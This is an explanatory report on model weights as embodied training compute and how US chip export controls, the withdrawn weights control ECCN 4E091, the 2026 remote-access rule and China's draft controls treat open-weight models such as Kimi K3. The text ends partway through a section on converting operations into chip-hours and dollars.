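# Trained model weights as embodied compute and the logic of chip export controls

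## Chips, training runs and model weights

Chip export controls are government rules on who may buy advanced computer chips and the machines that contain them. The current US controls on AI chips date from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers them, restricted sales to China with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS has revised that rule several times since. Over the same years, a number of companies, many of them Chinese, have published trained AI models as files that anyone can download. Training such a model takes a great deal of computing, and "embodied compute" is the amount of arithmetic that went into its final training. Anyone who downloads the file gets the result without owning the chips that did the arithmetic.

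### How a language model is made

A large language model is a program that continues text. For any passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. A neural network computes these probabilities in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers, called weights or parameters, and passes the sums on. The weights start out random, so the network at first produces gibberish, and training adjusts them to improve its predictions.

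Training begins with pretraining, in which developers feed text through the network, compare its prediction for each token with the token that actually comes next, and slightly adjust every weight that contributed so that the right token would have been more probable. Whatever the network holds of grammar or chemistry accumulates from these corrections. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, pretrained one of its models on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). Pretraining a leading model generally takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

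A model that has only been pretrained continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, since it may answer a question with more questions. Post-training fixes this. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Scores for conversation are often based on human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so developers can run RL at very large scale.

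Bengio and colleagues class post-training as moderately compute-intensive and very labour-intensive. The compute rating may be going out of date at the most ambitious developers. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, describes an elaborate post-training process for Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3. The company trained nine separate "teacher" models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained a single model to reproduce their abilities. It also created 51.2 million small virtual machines in which models could practise and take tests.

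Pretraining and post-training together make up the final training run. Using the finished model is called inference, and it does not change the weights. Inference also uses compute, and it has used more since developers began to train "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

### The weights file

When training ends, the developer has a very long list of numbers and a description of how to arrange them into a network. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its *Kimi K3* model card. Moonshot opened the model to paying users on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company called it the first open model of that size and conceded that it still trailed two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter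 Interconnects and has trained open models, judged that K3 had cut the lag behind the best closed or American models from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

The size of the file depends on the number of weights and how many bits each one takes up. Moonshot stores K3's weights in a 4-bit format and, from supervised fine-tuning onward, trained the model to tolerate the coarse rounding this causes. At 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion weights come to 1.4 terabytes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the actual download as 1.56 terabytes. Most of the difference is probably the format's scaling factors and some parts of the model kept at higher precision. At the more traditional 16 bits, the same model would take up 5.6 terabytes.

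Either version fits on ordinary hard drives. Downloading the 1.56 terabytes takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Running the model is much harder than storing it, and Moonshot recommends running it on a linked system of 64 or more AI chips.

### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed.) Developers often leave the total unpublished, but outsiders can estimate it from the hardware:

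operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the rate at which a chip would work if it never had to wait. For the H100, an NVIDIA chip that has become a common yardstick, it is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The figure is easy to get wrong by a factor of two because NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 trillion. According to a footnote in the datasheet, NVIDIA (2024), such speeds assume "sparsity", a technique that skips multiplications by zero, and are halved without it. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists both values, 989.4 and 1,978.9 trillion. Ordinary language-model training makes little use of sparsity, so the lower number is the right one to multiply when estimating training compute.

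Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a run actually achieves. Chips stand idle while numbers travel from memory or from other chips, and a cluster of thousands loses time whenever a part fails and the run has to restart from a saved copy. Take 40% as an assumption for the sake of an example. Then 10,000 H100s working for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, perform

10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

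The same total can come from 20,000 chips running for 45 days, or from chips half as fast running for 180 days. A developer with worse chips can therefore compensate by using more of them, training for longer, or hiring engineers who raise utilisation. Each option has drawbacks. Larger clusters spend more of their time on communication, and a model that takes twice as long to train reaches the market after its rivals. Export controls act on the number of chips and their speed, but leave training time and utilisation to the developer.

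### Total processing performance

A regulator has to classify a chip before anybody trains anything with it. The US rules measure chips by total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because chip makers count each step as two operations, so the speed on a datasheet can usually stand in for 2 × MacTOPS.

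The H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits it runs twice as fast, at 1,979 trillion operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 is again about 15,800. The rule multiplies speed by bit length so that a maker cannot move a chip into another class by quoting its speed at a different precision.

The main US threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. The formula uses a chip's speed without sparsity, as a later threshold of 21,000 confirms. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory, as an example of a chip below that threshold. With the sparsity figure, the H200's TPP would be about 31,700.

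TPP measures only a chip's peak arithmetic performance. It does not measure how fast data reaches the chip from memory, which the 2026 rule limits separately, or how well thousands of chips work together.

### Mixture-of-experts models

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but it uses only 104 billion of them, under 4%, to process any one token. In most of its layers, the weights are divided into separate blocks called experts. Each of these layers has 896 experts, and a small routing network selects 16 for each token. Two further experts process every token, as do the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. During training, different kinds of tokens go to different experts, so the model can store far more than it uses at any moment.

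The design separates two numbers that used to move together. The size of the file depends on all the parameters, and so does the memory needed to hold the model. The arithmetic depends on the active ones. By a standard rule of thumb, each active parameter costs about six operations per training token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Kimi K2, with one trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active, therefore needed roughly

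6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

for pretraining, a tenth of the imaginary run above. Had all trillion parameters worked on every token, the figure would have been about 9 × 10²⁵, three times that run. Anyone who reads a headline parameter count as a measure of training compute can thus be wrong by a factor of thirty.

K3's training compute is harder to calculate this way because NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* page lists the size of the text training data as "Undisclosed". Each token takes a little over three times as much compute as in K2, since 104 billion parameters are active instead of 32 billion. Moonshot also puts K3's overall scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times K2's, meaning that K3 gets more capability from the same compute. If that is right, a count of operations alone understates the gap in capability between the two models.

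### Open-weight, fully open and closed models

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are closed models. Their weights stay on computers their developers control, and customers send text and receive text back. The developers can filter requests, raise the price or cut off an account.

With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and enough of the design to run them. Users can run the model on their own machines, train it further on their own data and pass copies on. The developer cannot delete copies that others hold. The licence sets the terms of use, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* licence is fairly permissive. Anyone may use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, but a business that sells access to it needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Very large consumer products must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely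 internal use is exempt from both conditions.

A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, so others can inspect how it was made and, if they have the chips, repeat the training run. The best-known examples are the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. Fully open models have generally been smaller and weaker than the best open-weight ones. News reports often call K3 "open-source", including Lv (2026), *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot released a technical report and some of its training software with the weights, which is more than many developers offer, but K3 is still an open-weight model because Moonshot did not release the training data.

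### Why governments control compute

Making an advanced model takes data, methods, skilled people and compute, and of these compute is the easiest for a government to control. Text and code are easy to copy, and researchers publish their methods and change employers. Chips are physical objects with a maker, a buyer and a location, and they are hard to hide in large numbers. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 10,000 in the example above can draw seven megawatts, not counting cooling. Few firms can make such chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading ones, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Because chips can be counted and tested, BIS can attach conditions to them that would not work for an algorithm. Its 2026 rule caps shipments of a given chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States and requires an independent laboratory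 to test samples from each shipment.

Bengio and colleagues attribute AI progress over the past decade mostly to larger training runs. More of the recent gains have come from post-training and from letting models work longer on each answer, but both also use compute. BIS bases its chip controls on this dependence on compute. In the preamble to a January 2025 rule, BIS (2025) argued that frontier models could help an adversary design weapons and plan military operations, and that developing such models requires the processing power of advanced chips.

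More compute tends to produce a more capable model, but the link can be loose, as Moonshot's K3 illustrates. Lambert believes that Moonshot came close to Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources. He offers several possible reasons, including that Chinese laboratories have had fewer customers to serve and so could use more of their chips for training, and that catching up takes fewer resources than going first. He also reports hearing that some of these laboratories have obtained substantial compute by evading the controls, which would make the achievement less impressive than it looks.

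BIS restricts chips because of the models that a country could train and run on them. A company in Shanghai needs a US licence to import a single H100 from the United States, but anyone in Shanghai or Tehran with enough disk space can download the weights of K3. This raises the question of what the rationale for chip controls implies when a developer publishes the model itself.

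## What US export rules cover: chips, rented computing and weights

Since 2022 the US government has applied its AI export rules to chips, then on paper to the weights of the strongest closed models, and most recently to computing that Chinese companies rent in other countries. BIS has never required a licence for published weights. It deliberately left them out in January 2025 and gave its reasons, but the exclusion also follows from a much older principle that the export regulations do not cover published technology.

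### Chips and their buyers

The October 2022 rule required a licence to ship advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China, and restricted exports of the machines that make such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated its reasons in the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had wanted to keep certain foreign military and intelligence services from becoming able to develop advanced AI themselves. It expected them to use AI for faster military planning, autonomous systems, electronic warfare and mass surveillance, and it thought the chips would help China design and test weapons.

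In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to the rest of Country Group D:5, its list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. It also began requiring a licence for deliveries anywhere to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. Otherwise a Beijing company could have avoided the requirement by buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore.

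These rules covered chips that somebody shipped or handed over. BIS did not count it as an export when a Chinese company rented time on chips in someone else's data centre or downloaded a trained model.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions. Little changed for 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Embargoed countries stayed under their existing strict rules. Every other country received an allocation of 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027 (about 50,000 H100s). Companies that passed a security review could install more, up to 633 million TPP per company and country at the start of 2025 and 5.06 billion in 2027 (roughly 40,000 and 320,000 H100s). BIS based these company limits on the clusters it expected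 the largest training runs to need, and set them about twelve months behind.

The rule also created the first US control on model weights. BIS reasoned that a model's design and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, while the weights are not. A country with everything except the weights cannot use the model, and it would need thousands of advanced chips to train its own. Weights are also easier to steal than chips, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. BIS added that anyone who has the weights can more easily remove the developer's safeguards, such as a refusal to help with weapons.

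BIS controlled the weights for much the same reason it controlled the chips. Both gave a country access to advanced models, so a leak of the weights would have made the chip rules less effective.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

Every item on the Commerce Department's control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS created ECCN 4E091 for model weights. It covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, about three times the compute of the example run of 10,000 H100s for 90 days.

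Under the technical notes to the entry, the operations counted include those used in pretraining and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and curate the data. BIS's worked example uses the same six-operation rule of thumb as the estimate for Kimi K2. The count is close to what "embodied compute" means, since it leaves out the experiments a developer runs before choosing a final design.

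Developers also had to count some of the computation behind data that another model had written. If more than a tenth of the training operations were spent on unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, largely on unpublished text from a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶. Its total is then over 2 × 10²⁶, and its weights fall under the control. If the text had come from an open-weight model, the company would have added only the operations used to generate it. BIS evidently saw that a model can acquire some of the value of another model's training run through its outputs, but it counted that run only when the other model's weights were unpublished.

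BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because companies already stored weaker models around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so a lower threshold would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation, at 10²⁶ and above, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS called training compute a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

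The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume that it should refuse applications to export such weights to countries other than the 18 partners. Companies from the partner countries could receive them without a licence if they met security conditions, and could hold them anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS defended this strictness by arguing that a terrorist organisation that obtained the weights once could have the model's full abilities permanently, and that nobody could easily stop further copies.

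The control also covered weights made abroad. Under a foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain foreign goods because US technology went into making them. BIS applied this to closed models trained above the threshold on chips subject to US rules, whatever the developer's nationality. A French company's closed model could therefore have needed a US licence to leave France.

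The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a list of "red flags", circumstances in which an exporter has to look more closely at a customer. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* addressed rented computing through red flag 28, a warning to cloud providers that help a foreign-headquartered customer train a model covered by 4E091. The flag depended on what the customer was training, so renting alone did not trigger it.

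BIS put no new restrictions on apps and programming interfaces that let people abroad use a closed model over the internet. It presented hosted access as a safe way to share the benefits of advanced AI, because the weights stay where they are.

### The exclusion for open weights

BIS exempted open-weight models completely, partly because it knew of none at the time that had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less compute and partly because closed developers had better methods that they kept secret. It also saw benefits in openness, because small research groups can study the safety of open models and work on defences against AI-enabled attacks, and small companies can build products on them. BIS said such companies had done well in foreign-language translation.

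BIS concluded that "for now" the benefits outweighed the risks, and promised to keep watching. Its judgment about the gap was the most time-sensitive part of that conclusion. If Lambert is right about how far K3 narrowed the gap eighteen months later, BIS would now have to base its case much more on the benefits of openness and less on the weakness of the models.

An exemption for open weights raises an obvious question about closed models built on top of them. A company might download an open model, train it further and keep the result private. BIS did not want a small amount of extra training to bring such a model under the control, so it wrote a test into Note 1 of the entry. The derived model stayed exempt unless the extra training came to more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or more than 25% of a reference number, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵. The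 regulation itself has 2.5 × 10²⁵, and that is the text with legal force.)

The reference number comes from Note 2. It is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, using the most efficient published methods. Note 2 also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than that. BIS argued that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was available for download.

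To see how the two notes work together, suppose the reference number, the compute needed to match the best open model, is 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations is above the original threshold but below the reference number, so it needs no licence. A company that starts from an open model may add up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the reference number, and keep the resulting model closed without needing a licence. If the best open model were much weaker, the fixed allowance of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations would apply instead, which is still eight times the estimated pretraining compute of Kimi K2.

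Each stronger open release would therefore have loosened the control on closed models. The test used something close to "replacement compute", the operations a newcomer would need today to train an equally capable model. Replacement compute falls as methods improve, but BIS said its reference number should not fall, so that exporters could rely on it. Over time the number would have overstated the compute needed to reproduce the best open model, and the control would have exempted more closed models than a current estimate would justify.

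Note 2 also measured models by operations, whereas the preamble refers to how powerful a model is, and using more operations doesn't always produce a more powerful model. An inefficient developer could need a licence for a mediocre model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, while a very efficient one could train a better model with half as many without needing a licence.

### Why published technology falls outside the rules

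Even without the exemption, BIS would have had difficulty reaching open models. Its controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and section 734.7 excludes published technology and software from those regulations. Broadly, technology is "published" once its owner makes it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. A physics paper in an open journal therefore needs no licence, even if its subject would otherwise be sensitive. Note 1 to ECCN 4E091 applied the same principle to model weights, citing section 734.7.

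The principle made the AI Diffusion Rule oddly stricter about private transfers than about publication. A developer who wanted to send closed weights to a single customer in India would have faced a presumption of denial, but could have posted the same weights online for everyone, including the Chinese military, without permission. BIS accepted this result knowingly, since it discussed the benefits and risks of letting developers publish without a licence.

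The principle has exceptions. The regulations have long treated encryption software differently. According to a note in the control list, BIS controls it for what it does rather than for any information it contains. Certain files for 3D-printing firearms also remain controlled after someone posts them online. A similar exception for weights is conceivable, because a weights file is more like a working tool than a scientific paper. BIS left room for this in 2025 when it wrote that it was "not today" imposing controls on open-weight models.

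An exception would be of limited help, because somebody has to apply for the licence, and for K3 that would be Moonshot, in Beijing. BIS could claim authority over the weights if Moonshot trained them on American chips, as it did for foreign closed models, but it would then be requiring a Chinese company to get a US licence to publish a file in China. American developers would presumably comply, so the rule's main effect might be to leave open weights to Chinese companies. After publication, there is no longer a single holder to regulate.

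### From the withdrawn rule to the Chinese subsidiaries

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025. That month, with the Trump administration in office and industry and allied governments protesting, BIS told its officials not to enforce it. BIS also promised to formally rescind the rule and issue a replacement, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The rescission and replacement both took eighteen months, and in the meantime ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations without practical effect.

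In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its rules on exporting advanced chips to China, which until then it had refused to license by default. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS said it would decide case by case on chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. It said the change would preserve American leadership in AI (BIS, 2026).

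The conditions show that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was already considering who would use the chips remotely as well as who would own them. Besides the volume cap and the laboratory tests, the buyer must be a non-military user and screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. The applicant must also give BIS a list of remote users who are located, or have a parent company, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

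The May 2025 announcement had also accidentally created doubt about the 2023 rule on subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved that rule to a different section of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters began to ask whether the subsidiary rule still applied. In May 2026 BIS said that it did. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the guidance confirmed that advanced chips still need a licence if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia was therefore covered all along, but Chinese companies could still rent chips that a Malaysian company owned.

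### Whether using a hosted model is an export

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. A Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), called the result a licensing system in practice, although an executive order of the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

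Anthropic's models are closed, so customers never receive the weights. BIS's past opinions suggest that nothing is exported when someone abroad uses such a model. The law firm Wiley summarises these opinions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through a cloud service is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It also took the view that a foreigner who remotely uses software on American servers has not received an export, so long as they cannot download the software and do not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

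The government's best argument rests on the last condition. "Technology" in export law includes technical information, so a model's answers could amount to an export if they explained how to make something on the control list. Older hosted software, such as a program for stress calculations, seldom did this, but a general-purpose model can be asked about almost anything. This argument supports controls on particular answers or customers better than it supports withdrawing a model altogether, since most users are writing code or summarising documents. The government could also abandon the earlier opinions, since they were BIS's interpretations of its own rules, but that would reverse a position it took as recently as January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict hosted access.

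If hosted access counts as an export, the difference between closed and open models grows. The Commerce Department can order an American company to cut off its customers within a day, but nobody can cut off the users of a downloaded model, even one almost as capable as the closed model.

### The rule on rented computing

The replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. This is unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

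*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "AI", because a recent executive order changed the government's terminology. Its stated purpose is to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". The preamble also refers to the "training or running" of such models, so the rule covers inference too. The dangers it lists are better weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation.

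The new section 744.24 requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to re-export or transfer them abroad, if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country access to a significant volume of computing. The volume is significant if the chips' combined TPP exceeds 12,000,000. That is about 760 H100s, which at 40% utilisation could repeat Kimi K2's pretraining in roughly four months. BIS decides applications case by case.

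Formally, BIS still does not treat renting out a chip as an export. It regulates the movement of the chip and attaches a condition about what the data centre does with it. This lets BIS keep most of its 2009 opinion while closing much of the gap the opinion left. As a result, the rule appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States.

Several details make the control harder to avoid, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains:

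- A data centre that begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold after it has received its chips needs a licence from that point, and so can later owners.
- An American chip stays under the control when a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.
- Linked data centres count as one. They are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance their workload and copy data as a unified whole.

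The rule is probably stricter for training than for inference because it counts linked sites together. A company that wants 5,000 chips for a single training run has to connect them, so they all count toward the threshold, but a company answering customers' questions can spread the questions across ten separate sites, each below the threshold. BIS may have to decide whether a cloud company could keep such sites separate enough, and Morrison Foerster expects the industry to comment on how the threshold works.

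Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk restrictions on future exports to them. BIS exempts the commercial recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which it does not regard as the same kind of threat. The exemption is likely to matter a good deal to China's large internet companies, though the same chips could presumably also be used to train language models.

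The rule is also meant to keep chips from reaching China through other countries. Exporters now need a licence to export to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip rules.

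The same rule finally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including ECCN 4E091, so the control list no longer has an entry for model weights. A company in Shanghai now needs a US licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, but export law protects a closed developer's weights less than it did on paper in January 2025. Their protection depends instead on the developer's own security and its interest in keeping a valuable file secret.

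At the start of December 2026, the rule had not changed since publication. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027 and could change the rule afterwards. Parts of it may also be disputed, because BIS made claims about the legality of earlier arrangements with Chinese customers that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

### China's draft controls

China's proposed export controls are also looser for open models. The draft, proposed on October 16, 2026, covers 23 AI technologies. It would apply to deploying restricted models overseas but not to accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). It would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

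## The argument that a released model transfers a training run

American export rules restrict chips and, since November 2026, rented computing, but they leave published weights alone. Some critics of the chip controls regard this as a contradiction. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The US government denies China advanced chips because those chips yield capable models.
2. The weights of a trained model are that yield. Anyone who holds them, and has enough hardware to run them, has the model's abilities.
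3. Copying weights costs almost nothing, and nobody can call the copies back.
4. Therefore a developer who publishes a model's weights gives away what the chip controls exist to withhold.

### Who makes the argument

*Self-Destructing Models* (2022), by Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford, makes an early version of the argument. It says that chip controls may hinder pretraining but do not necessarily stop people from running a model or adapting it on a small scale "once model parameters are available". The 2023 revision points to an open-source project that had run versions of Meta's LLaMA on a MacBook Pro. The paper is concerned more with misuse than with rivalry with China, and one of its examples is an oppressive government that adapts a language model to identify dissidents. It proposes training models so that adapting them to a chosen harmful task would take as many resources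 as starting from scratch. In a small experiment, a language model trained this way resisted learning to identify people's gender but could still classify their professions. If the method worked on large models, published weights would give users the benefit of the training run for some tasks but not for others.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) applies the argument to China. US rules make it hard for Chinese companies to buy the latest chips, but these companies can still download Meta's Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss, which American developers trained on such chips, and develop them further. The paper also argues that frontier capability does not require large pretraining runs. This weakens its point about China, because a download that spares a developer a large run is worth less if the developer can reach the frontier without one.

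*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) treats the transfer as a benefit. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI processors. Other countries can download models trained by others, usually smaller ones, and so partly bypass a hardware barrier that he calls "otherwise insurmountable".

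A different criticism of the controls often gets confused with this one. An August 2026 essay in Just Security, an online law and policy forum, argues that China's open-weight models have exposed the limits of a strategy of denial, because Chinese firms have kept releasing them despite the restrictions. The essay questions whether denying chips stops Chinese companies from training good models, whereas the argument about released weights assumes that it does and objects that a released model gives them the result of a training run anyway.

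People also draw opposite conclusions from the spread of open weights. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes Beijing's support for open weights as a hedge against American bans on computing exports. *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that compute becomes the deciding factor as Chinese and American models approach parity, and that Washington should press its advantage in chip manufacturing. On that view, open weights make chips more important, presumably because a country with more chips can make more use of the same model. Khawam (2026) takes a position between the two in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that developers lose control of weights once they publish them but that export controls can still work at the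 right chokepoints.

### How well the premises hold

The official rationale for chip export controls rests on the link between chips and capable models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in January 2025 that leading developers had increased the computing power and data used for their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and that they planned clusters many times larger by 2030. The link is real but imprecise. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls training compute "only a high-level proxy" for what a model can do, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) doubts whether large training runs are still the key chokepoint.

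Chips also have uses other than producing models. BIS has argued since 2022 that even small numbers of advanced chips help military and intelligence services, for example with weapons modelling. A weights file provides no computing power for such work, so the controls keep some of their purpose even when developers publish weights. BIS also no longer denies every advanced chip export to China, having begun in January 2026 to review H200-class exports case by case.

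*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating AI chips like enriched uranium, since governments can keep track of them. The comparison is useful partly because it fails for the product of a chip cluster, which is a file. Uranium remains a physical material from the mine to the weapon, so inspectors can guard the product as well as the plant.

The claim that the weights are the yield of a training run has support from people who want to protect weights. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper about hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, weights hold the developer's accumulated investment "in a compact, executable form", and a competitor who takes them can run or adapt them at negligible cost. Another article in Just Security adds that the holder can study the weights to build competing systems. But the claim is the most disputable step in the argument, because a developer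 uses much of its computing on experiments whose results stay outside the file (see "Experiments, data and know-how that the weights file leaves out"), and the file may be out of date within months (see "How fast the compute in a trained model loses value").

Few people dispute that released models are easy to copy, since even Kimi K3 downloads in a few hours. Some companies are trying to make their models harder to copy. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two methods: encrypting weights so that only verified hardware can decrypt them, and building a model permanently into a chip's transistors, as the company Taalas has done. Export officials could treat a model that existed only in silicon like any other chip. Neither method helps a developer who wants to publish its model's weights. Running a copy can be expensive, however (see "The chips needed to run a released model").

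Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on what the controls are for. A released model adds to a country's capability stock, meaning the models it holds and what they can do. It does not directly add to the country's training capacity, meaning the chips, power, skills and data it can use to produce new models. Gomes makes the same point about poorer countries, which do not gain the ability to train their own models by being able to run somebody else's cheaply. If the US government mainly wants to limit training capacity, a release gives away less than the argument implies (see "Should chip controls aim at existing models or at training capacity?").

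### Embodied and replacement compute

The size of the transfer depends on which quantity one counts. Embodied compute is the number of operations used in a model's final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, counts shared operations only once when a developer releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 will still embody 10²⁶ operations in 2035, when it may be of little use.

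Replacement compute is the number of operations a recipient would need today to train an equally capable model itself, so it depends on the date and the recipient. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, and a year later another company can reach the same capability with 2.5 times less compute. (Moonshot claims a gain of about that size between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.) That company's replacement compute is 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so downloading the weights saves it only that much. For a less skilled company that wastes half its compute, replacement compute might be 2 × 10²⁶, twice the embodied figure. A company that doesn't know how to train such a model could not replace it with any amount of compute.

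Replacement compute suits the argument better because it measures the computing the recipient would otherwise have had to do with chips. It is also harder to estimate. Embodied compute can be calculated from the hardware and the training time, but replacement compute requires a judgment about what counts as "equally capable". Two models with the same score on programming tests may differ widely in their ability in Arabic or chemistry.

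Two further corrections tend to reduce the transfer. A release saves a recipient no compute if it can already download an equally good model. BIS applied this reasoning when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. Training compute also cannot be multiplied by the number of downloads, although the phrase "embodied compute" suggests it can. If a hundred companies download a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, they have a hundred copies of one result, not the equivalent of 10²⁸ operations. The release saves compute only for companies that would otherwise have trained something similar, and most of the hundred would not have tried.

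### From operations to chips and dollars

Denain and Wu convert operations into money with a formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The calculation uses the H800's peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The H800 is a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower memory and connections. The calculation assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

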